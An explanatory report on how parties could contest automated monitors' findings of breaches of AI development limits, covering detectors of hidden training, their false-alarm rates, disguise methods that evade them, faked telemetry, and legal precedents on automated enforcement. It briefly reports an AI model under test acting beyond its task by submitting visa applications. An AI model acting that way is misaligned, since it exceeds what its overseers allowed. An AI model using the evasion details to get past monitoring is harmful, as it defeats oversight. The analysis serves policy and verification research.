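# Challenging an AI monitor's finding that a developer, researcher or state broke limits on AI development

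## Development limits, AI monitors and the right to answer an accusation

A development limit is a rule on how companies, researchers and states may build artificial intelligence. It can cap the computation used to train a model, make owners of AI chips declare them, ban a line of research, or require a developer to assess a model's risks. Compliance with any of these rules is hard to check because training takes place in private data centres and runs on private code, and outsiders see almost nothing of either. People who design these rules therefore pay close attention to monitoring, and some of the monitoring they propose is automatic.

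A monitor is an automated system that watches for breaches of a development limit. It may be a simple classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) attached to a power meter, or an AI model that reads a company's code and logs. A flag is raw output from the monitor that points to a possible breach. A finding carries more weight because it is a formal statement, by an institution or conceivably by the monitor itself, that a named party broke a rule. Some flags will be false alarms, pointing at parties that broke no rule, and even an accurate monitor produces these when real breaches are rare. A wrongly flagged company will want to know the charge, see the data behind it, give its side to someone with the power to drop the case, and appeal if that fails. Courts and agencies have dealt with similar complaints about automated enforcement in welfare fraud, financial sanctions and the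 removal of online posts, and much of what anyone can say about procedure for AI limits comes from that record.

### What the limits restrict

Computation caps are the easiest limits to write down. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a cap sets the most FLOP a run may use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways states could check each other's compliance with such rules. They note that the size of a run sometimes serves as a proxy for the risk from the resulting model. The proxy is rough and becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

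Chip rules apply before any training starts. A large training run needs thousands of AI chips, so a rule can require owners to declare them, keep them at known sites, or open those sites to inspectors. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the quantity of AI chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few firms make the chips and partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

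A research ban restricts ideas and code, such as work on more efficient training methods. Instruments can't detect a breach, so someone has to read the work and judge what it contributes to, and competent readers may disagree. Safety duties require a developer to do something, such as test a model, write down its risks or report an incident, so developers usually breach them by not doing it or by doing it badly.

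How someone can contest a monitor's finding depends on the type of limit they are accused of breaking. A dispute over a computation cap is about a number, so better measurement can settle it. Deciding whether someone broke a research ban or a safety duty takes judgement, so in those cases a monitor's output is closer to an opinion than to a measurement.

### What is in force in December 2026

No binding international cap on AI training exists. The firmest obligations are in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do a wide range of tasks) to keep technical documentation and meet other transparency duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.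 Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Training above 10^25 FLOP remains lawful; the threshold only affects which duties apply.

American arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

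The White House announced deadlines for the accord on 3 December, after its AI task force met the signatories. According to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the statement at greater length; Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article is used here only for the quotation. In that extract, the December deadline for technical controls covers only a roadmap and a timeline. The controls, meant to catch models that access digital systems in unexpected ways,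 will follow on whatever schedule the companies announce.

Under the accord, companies will run the monitors that watch their own models, and a committee of each company's board will review compliance. A signatory that fell short would therefore probably hear of it first from its own directors or from an auditor it had hired.

The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, lead the task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced the instruction to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Officials had also completed a framework for voluntary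 government reviews of advanced models by 1 August. The White House would not say at the time whether it would publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A company that has not seen the framework's criteria would find it hard to contest a judgement made under them.

The newest proposal comes from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, who on 22 November called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He suggested perplexity as one of the measurements, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th of N pieces that occur, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).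 A value of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely continuations, so lower values mean better prediction.

A perplexity limit would restrict the result of training, whereas a computation cap restricts an input. Developers would find it harder to be certain of obeying a perplexity limit, because they can budget operations in advance but can learn the perplexity only by measuring it, and the figure depends on the test text. Pachocki did not specify a level or a starting date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

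### A draft treaty with numbers in it

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a complete proposed text for a binding international limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from coalition authorities, who also monitor them, and smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would advance frontier AI or undermine verification. An Executive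 Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement.

These thresholds are strict. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both models would have been illegal under the draft. The draft bans training outright at a tenth of the level where the EU's extra duties begin.

A cluster within the chip limit can also cross the lower computation threshold. An owner may lawfully keep sixteen H100s at an unmonitored site. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP, above which a job needs approval, in roughly a week. The owner could therefore cross that threshold by letting a job run a few days longer than planned. The same cluster would take about two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

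Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Under such an agreement, a wrong finding would have serious consequences, because the draft allows sanctions, visa bans and, where the coalition thinks it necessary, the disruption of AI projects.

### Three jobs for a monitor

An automated system could measure physical signals, read code and records, or recommend and take action. Errors become more serious from each role to the next, and the proposals become more cautious about using machines.

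Physical measurement means inferring what chips are doing from the outside, for example from their power consumption. An ordinary classifier could do this, with no need for anything like a chatbot. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult when the suspect is a well-resourced state that wants to deceive. They propose temporary access to the code, which would provide the classifier with correctly labelled examples from the data centre being monitored. They find it more promising than classification alone to physically limit the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can still answer users' queries but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the means of finding undeclared chips, together with supply-chain tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site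 at another state's request).

Reading the records starts with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks part of it, for instance by re-running some declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second, a chip-hour is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. If the verifier confirms 98% of the hours, the remainder could hold at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, safely under a cap of 10^24. If it confirms only 95%, the remainder could hold 1.3 × 10^24, so an honest operator with untidy records can no longer use this method to show that it stayed under the cap.

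Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate another country's model to answer the harder questions about its capabilities. The system could confirm a complicated claim about the model to the other side without revealing anything else, which specialists call zero-knowledge verification. Scher and Thiergart add that this needs "favorable developments in AI technology." Much progress is still needed, since both rivals would have to trust the same system, and the science of evaluations is in its early stages even with human evaluators.

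In the MIRI outline, people decide what to do next. Coalition authorities approve training runs, inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips, and the Executive Council governs. Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement, and they define verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. That confidence is less than a finding, and someone still has to decide how much of it justifies a penalty.

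One suggestion that comes close to machine enforcement is to design AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. Such a system would apply its own interpretation of the treaty whenever it refused a task. For the researcher who was refused, this would work like a penalty, with no written charge and nobody obvious to appeal to.

### The accused and what they need

Due process is the set of safeguards that a decision-maker owes a party before penalising it: notice of the charge, access to the evidence, a hearing, an impartial decider, reasons for the decision and an appeal. Contestability is the accused's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. A party can have due process with very little contestability. If the evidence is a score from a classifier that nobody outside the agency can re-run, a company may receive notice, attend a hearing and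 read the reasons without being able to test the disputed finding.

A false finding would cause different problems for a company, a researcher and a state. A company might train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^24, while a classifier that monitors its power supply puts the run at 1.2 × 10^24. The company has logs, engineers and lawyers, but it must prove the true figure without exposing trade secrets. A doctoral student might publish code that speeds up the training of medical-imaging models, and an AI system that scans public code might classify it as banned research. The student may have no lawyer and may learn of the problem only when a cloud provider closes their account. A state might run a large computer for weather forecasting that another government's software misidentifies as an undeclared AI cluster. To clear its name, the state may have to open a site that it keeps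 closed for military reasons.

The possible speed of AI progress is a serious argument for keeping any procedure short. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If so, a two-year appeal could outlast the danger it concerns. But Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information and openings for authoritarian abuse among the drawbacks of their plan, and an accused party with no way to answer is exposed to both.

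### Findings on a monitor's word so far

No treaty limits AI development, so there is no treaty body that could rule against anyone based on an AI monitor's finding. Probably no regulator has ruled against anyone on that basis either, though this is less certain. The American accord is voluntary and leaves companies' own boards to review compliance. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, but it has had that power for only about four months. A regulator that opened a case because of an automated flag would also be under no obvious pressure to disclose that.

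## How often an automated alarm would be wrong

There are no real cases to count, so estimates of how often a monitor would wrongly flag a compliant party have to come from experiments. Several research groups published suitable experiments in 2026. They built detectors for one breach, in which a data centre declares that its chips only run inference (answering users' queries) but secretly trains a model on them. Each detector turns a physical signal into numerical features, reduces the features to a score, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold.

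### How a detector produces a flag

Training a large model makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. The chips compute at full power, slow down while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Inference uses power less regularly, because requests arrive at random and the chips handle them in changing batches. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the training cycle with a meter outside the operator's control. In their standard set-up, the meter reads the whole facility's power 20 times a second, though two readings a second were enough.

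Their software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, and compares each swing with the typical one in that frame. The logarithm of the ratio is the feature, L. Real training runs do not keep perfect time, since an overheating chip or a congested cable slows them down, so the software picks one frequency per frame and searches for the best path through all the frames. The score of a path is

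V = (1/N) × [Σ L − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

where N is the number of frames and k_j is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j. Σ L adds up the strength of the signal along the path, and the other sum is a penalty for moving from one frequency to another. A strong rhythm that drifts slowly scores high. Random fluctuations score low, because a path can follow them only by jumping about.

The software always returns some best path, so V means little until someone compares it with scores from innocent sites. Kimpson and colleagues simulated sites whose main job really was inference and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. By design, this threshold wrongly flags one in a hundred innocent five-minute windows. One innocent trace that they plot scored 0.73, so it was not flagged.

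### Detection and false-alarm rates

Without concealment, this detector caught at least 96% of training windows at that 1% false-alarm rate. But a day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would be wrongly flagged about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each window, the software calculates p, roughly the share of 5,000 innocent windows that scored at least as high, and converts it into e = 1/(2√p). It multiplies the e-values through the day and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. In theory, this keeps the chance of an alarm at an innocent site below 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three alarms, or 0.15%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.44%.

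The researchers also tried eight ways for an operator to disguise training. The strongest hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model under this disguise took 93% more computation. All the power data were simulated. The training simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real traces. An innocent site would be running inference, so the false-alarm rate depends mostly on the less tested part of the simulation.

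*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier tested on real chips. Nvidia's processors already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and the researchers recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their software computes 166 features from each short window of readings, and 400 decision trees together use these to estimate the probability that the chip is training. On runs it had not seen before, the classifier caught 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

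A simpler test based on a common measure, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory, would have done much worse. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell inside the range typical of training. This is why their features concentrate on how the readings change over time. Their test set also left out some ordinary work of a commercial data centre, including inference for many users at once, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics, so the results don't show how often such work would set off the alarm.

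The monitor outputs a probability, so the threshold for raising an alarm can be changed without retraining. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false positives to catch every run, while a cloud provider would set the threshold higher to avoid flagging its customers. The error rate therefore depends partly on a policy decision that the accuser makes in advance, and an accused developer has good reason to ask what the threshold was and who chose it.

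Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using 30 features that mostly described how the signal's energy spreads over frequencies. It recognised undisguised training 94–100% of the time. The accuracy figure doesn't separate missed training from false alarms, but even if every error had been other work labelled as training, the false-alarm rate among the 420 recordings that weren't training would have been about 7%.

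Tom Kimpson, who led the facility-power study, has since tried a different approach. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else. It raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong, so that a single odd moment doesn't trigger it. Over a test day on one chip, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a single chip would cause about 1,000 false alarms a year. But the rate is uncertain because it is based on one event, which is statistically compatible with anything from an alarm every hour and a half to one every two weeks.

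| Detector | Data | Training caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | At least 96% of five-minute windows without concealment; 87% of day-long traces under the strongest concealment | 1% per window; 0.1% per day by design, 0.15% in simulation |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 real runs, nine chip models | 98.90% | 3.06% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 real five-second recordings, one chip | 94–100% | At most about 7%, inferred from accuracy |
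| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of real recordings, one chip | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours |

### The chance that a flag is true

None of these rates is the probability that a flagged party is guilty. That also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored cases in which a breach really occurs. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(breach | flag) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

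Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of their classifier's training flags were correct, on a data set in which 62% of the runs were training. If only one case in a thousand were hidden training, about 3% of the classifier's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Suppose an inspectorate monitors 1,000 data centres every day for a year with the test designed by Kimpson and colleagues, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Five of the centres each train secretly for 30 days, using the strongest concealment, and the test has an 87% chance of catching each one on any given day of its training. The 150 days of secret training produce about 130 true flags, while the other 364,850 site-days produce about 365 false ones. Only 26% of the flags are true, and about 30% of the innocent sites, or roughly 300, are flagged at least once during the year.

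Better detection would hardly raise the share of flags that are true, which would reach only 29% even if the test caught every guilty day. The false-alarm rate matters far more. The share falls to 19% at the 0.15% rate that the simulation produced, and below 8% at 0.44%, the top of the interval. In a year when nobody cheats, the inspectorate still receives 365 flags, all of them false.

Kimpson and colleagues give the 0.1% as a rate per run, but by a run they mean one continuous 24-hour trace from one site, whereas a large training run lasts for weeks or months. The example assumes that a new test starts every morning. The verifier can instead continue the same test for as long as it likes, and the 0.1% limit then covers the whole period. If each test lasted a year, there would be about one false flag a year across all 1,000 sites.

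The drawback is that the product of e-values shrinks while a site is innocent. The logarithm of e averages 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, in an innocent window, so each innocent day multiplies the product by roughly e^−56. If a secret run began after six innocent months, even the highest possible score in every window would take about ten days to lift the product past 1,000, and a well-disguised run might never reach that level. Verifiers would have to restart the test periodically, and each restart adds a new 0.1% risk of falsely flagging an innocent site. With weekly restarts, the inspectorate would receive about 52 false flags a year, and 5% of innocent sites would be flagged at least once. About 26% of flags would still be true, because a month-long secret run would set off a weekly test only four or five times.

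### Repeated flags and unusual workloads

One remedy is to act only on sites that draw three or more flags in a year. If errors occur at random, each innocent site in the daily example has a 0.6% chance of drawing that many, so the number of wrongly suspected sites would fall from about 300 to about six. Most of the five guilty sites would still qualify, though perhaps one would not, because about one in eight of the disguised runs in the simulation would have escaped this test however long it continued. It would be reasonable to send inspectors to the resulting list of about ten sites, four or five of them guilty.

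Errors can also fall consistently on particular kinds of workload. Kimpson and colleagues tested loads that have a training-like rhythm but don't produce a trained model. These included a non-AI program that loops at the same pace, inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and the oscillation of a chip's own power controller. The verifier used more sophisticated classifiers than the path score, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary inference. Every classifier labelled each of these loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

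A site that runs such a load for legitimate reasons would draw a flag nearly every day, because the cause of the error persists. Suppose ten of the innocent sites in the example are like this. They add about 3,650 false flags a year, ten times as many as chance produces at all the other sites, and the share of true flags falls to about 3%. All ten meet the three-flag rule within days. The list of suspects now holds about 16 innocent sites, most of them there because their work is unusual.

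Better statistical analysis of the same meter's readings can't solve this. Kimpson and colleagues point out that any detector that relies on the power trace will flag two loads equally often if their traces are the same. They mention a partial remedy from astronomy, where searches for gravitational waves discard signals that match a catalogue of known instrument noise. A verifier could keep a similar catalogue for each facility, but building it would require access to the hardware, and a dishonest operator who knew its contents could exploit it. Otherwise, the operator needs evidence other than the power trace to clear the site.

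A detector could also correctly flag training by a party that broke no rule, because many rules would allow some training, as the MIRI draft does for small runs. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would pick up permitted fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and permitted small runs, and that measuring a run's size would take a different technique.

### Errors that begin elsewhere

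Mistakes can occur before or after the instrument takes a reading. An operator's declaration can be wrong by accident, for instance when a clerk leaves a job out of the register. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues write that verifiers would have to look for undeclared uses of declared clusters, undeclared clusters and false usage reports. From outside, an honest omission can look like any of these.

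Kimpson measured the effect of one such gap. His detector needs reference recordings of all the declared work, and he tested it with recordings that included answers to queries but no idle time. In his example of how this could happen without cheating, the operator declares everything but the inspectors record only part of it. On the test day, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This error is easy to notice, but other faults in the reference, including deliberate tampering, make the monitor miss training and raise no alarm on declared work. The experiment did not measure how often honest operators or inspectors leave such gaps.

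Disputes over FLOP arise when two parties count the same run differently. Suppose an operator's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and performed 5 × 10^23 useful operations. An accuser who multiplied chip-hours by peak speed would get 1.25 × 10^24, which is over a cap of 10^24. The parties may also disagree about whether to count failed experiments and the computation spent on generating training data. Power readings do not settle the matter, because a meter records only the product of the rate of operations and the energy used per operation. A site with inefficient chips would therefore seem to be doing more computation than it is.

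Ambiguous rules produce findings that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Scher and Thiergart list defining an AI chip and choosing which activities to monitor among the difficulties for any monitoring regime. A film studio with many graphics cards might own a reportable cluster under one definition but not under another. An error rate for such cases would be hard to define because it requires an agreed right answer.

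Planted evidence has attracted less attention than concealment. Kimpson and colleagues leave imitation training out of their study, reasoning that an operator who is hiding something gains nothing by manufacturing evidence of it. That reasoning is sound for operators, but it does not cover a customer or disgruntled employee who wants the operator to be accused, and the tests on training-like loads suggest that planting false evidence would work. Software under the operator's control reads chip telemetry, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such readings can be invented or replayed. Someone with the same control could do this to incriminate the operator as well as to conceal activity.

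AI models that read research documents would make a different kind of mistake, such as taking a student's harmless medical-imaging code for banned research. The closest work is on monitors that read the activity records of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a method that ranks these monitors' alarms for human review. The method does not cancel any alarms, so each one stands until a reviewer looks at it.

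The 2026 experiments measured false alarms on ordinary work and on a few training-like loads, and the effect of one incomplete reference. They did not measure the rates of honest misdeclaration, disputed FLOP counts, ambiguous rules, planted evidence or misread research. The 0.1% in the worked example excludes all of these problems, which would also occur in real accusations.

### Sanctions screening, a system that already works this way

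Banks have long run a similar system. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, and financial firms automatically check their customers and payments against these lists. As with daily tests of data centres, true matches are rare and the number of checks is enormous.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Allen and Hatfield (2025), describes software that has to match names despite abbreviations and typing errors. The software measures how similar two texts are and raises an alert above a threshold. A common measure is edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. In one of the paper's examples, "20 Rue Auguste Vacquerie" is six edits away from the same address written as "20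 Rue A. Vacquerie", but only four away from a different address, "22 Rue Auguste Vauquelin". Any threshold loose enough to catch the abbreviation also catches the wrong building. Allen and Hatfield observe that these methods accept false positives in order to reduce misses. Banks accept them because missing a sanctioned customer may lead to a fine, while a false alert takes some staff time and much of the inconvenience falls on the customer.

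They also tested whether large language models could do better. They took 689 names of organisations and street addresses from the OFAC lists and paired each with four variants, two that should match and two that should not, for 2,756 comparisons. On average the models cut false positives by 92% compared with the best conventional method and caught 11% more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so the researchers propose sending them only the uncertain cases. That is encouraging for monitors of AI development that could use a fast test first and a careful one afterwards. But half the pairs in this test were true matches, whereas almost none are in a bank's daily traffic, where a 92% cut would still leave about one false alert for every twelve the old method raised.

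The share of alerts that prove false in practice is harder to establish. Verifex puts it at 90–95% in *How we built a sanctions screening API*. This is weak evidence, because Verifex gives no source and sells a product meant to reduce the share, but the base-rate formula makes a high share unsurprising.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whose credit files carried an alert calling them a "potential match" to a name on the OFAC list. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold the alerts to businesses as an addition to its ordinary credit checks. Its software compared only first and last names, and the Court remarked that it "generated many false positives", since thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez, one of the 8,185, tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in 2011, and the staff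 told him that he could not because his name was on the government's "terrorist list". The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports that a jury awarded the group $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million.

The Supreme Court then set the judgment aside. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021), a law firm's note on the ruling, explains that people who seek damages in federal court for a private company's breach of a statute must show an actual injury, not just a potential one. The evidence showed that TransUnion had passed the alerts to third parties for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. The other 6,332 had a false accusation in their files but no standing to claim damages for it. An American developer could face the same obstacle if it sued a private auditor over a false flag that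 the auditor had never shared.

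## Notice of the accusation and the burden of proof

A false finding does limited harm if notice of it reaches the accused party in time for them to respond. The usual American legal standard comes from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), in which the Supreme Court required notice "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and to give them a chance to object.

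*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) applies that standard to government decisions made with the help of automated systems. It recommends that the notice tell people that a machine helped make the decision, how it reached its result, and what they would have to produce to contest it. The agency should also keep the exact version of the software, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges the decision. A regulator that retrained its monitor every month and kept no copies could not show, at a hearing six months later, how the monitor had produced the flag.

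The notice must also give the grounds for the accusation. Bellovin's *Contestability* cites *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which Michigan had refused welfare to Walter Barry and others because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies. They sued and won because the state had denied them due process. In Idaho, a statistical tool cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and generated the letters notifying them. According to Rane's *Position* (2025), the court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) found that the letters made it very hard to work out why a budget had fallen. The court also rejected the state's argument that the tool was a trade secret. A regulator that bought its AI monitor from a private vendor might well try the same argument.

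These rulings bind American governments, but a treaty body would be free to ignore them. Four large enforcement programmes show most clearly what happens when an agency neglects notice.

### Michigan: MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS checked the earnings that benefit claimants declared each week against the wages that employers reported each quarter. To compare them, it spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would credit them with earning $500 every week, including the seven in which they had truthfully declared no earnings.

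In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described what happened next. The mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which often went to an online account that the claimant no longer used. It asked whether they had meant to deceive the agency, but did not explain the grounds for suspicion. If they did not reply within ten days, the software entered a finding of fraud, and the agency could demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the sum.

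MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and found that the system was wrong in 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The broadcaster's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reports that more than 20,000 people were wrongly accused, so the review probably covered about 22,000 cases.

According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice, so many of the accused could not appeal in time. The 8% covers only appealed findings, so it leaves out people who missed the deadline because of poor notice. In January 2024, more than eight years after the period in which the state had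 accused them, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Australia: Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used the same kind of averaging nationwide between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. After averaging, a student who worked full time over the summer and drew benefits during term could look like someone who had worked all year and hidden the earnings.

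Before Robodebt, when the two records disagreed, Centrelink staff could ask the employer for payslips, and the agency had legal power to demand them. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide the payslips themselves, sometimes for work done years earlier. The early letters did not make clear that the agency would average the annual figure if no payslips arrived. The software then calculated a debt from that average and often added a 10% penalty. Centrelink took the money from later benefits or tax refunds, or used debt collectors.

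Robodebt has no error rate comparable with Michigan's, because the method was unlawful. The law required evidence that a debt existed, and an average of someone's annual income was not evidence of what they had earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In 2021 the court found that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

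### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office began introducing the Horizon accounting system into its branches in 1999. Horizon used each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash the branch should have. If there was less, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss that the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, had to repay. Subpostmasters had to accept Horizon's figures to keep trading, and many covered shortfalls from their own savings. Those who could not risked dismissal and prosecution.

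The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported total at more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". Prosecutors had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions by statute, without a separate appeal for each person, so nobody has worked out an error rate case by case.

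English law made this easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that when Parliament repealed this rule, an older common law presumption returned, and the defendant again had to show that the computer was not working. A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error logs, and the subpostmasters had little except the shortfall itself. When they sued as a group, the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

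The presumption that a computer was operating correctly would suit an AI monitor especially badly, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of innocent workloads is operating correctly when it does so. Landau and colleagues list this among the kinds of error that designers should expect, since a probabilistic tool gets some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job perfectly.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) opened a public call for evidence in January 2025 on the presumption that computers work properly. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argued that the prosecution should bear the burden. The ministry worried that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device had worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.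 CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a response from the professional body for legal executives, answered that standard forms of proof would soon emerge and practitioners would adjust.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that it would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. A later draft, in Parallel Parliament's record for 10 March, would have abolished the presumption and guaranteed defendants a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. A minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of bringing the issue to its "logical conclusion", as GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports. But in the March debate another Labour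 peer, Lord Beamish, complained that the presumption was still in place. It probably still applies. In September 2026 the ministry's website still labelled the exercise a closed call for evidence, which suggests that the ministry had not published a formal response.

Compensation has also been slow. Payments to subpostmasters passed £1 billion only in mid-2025, more than five years after the High Court's ruling on the software.

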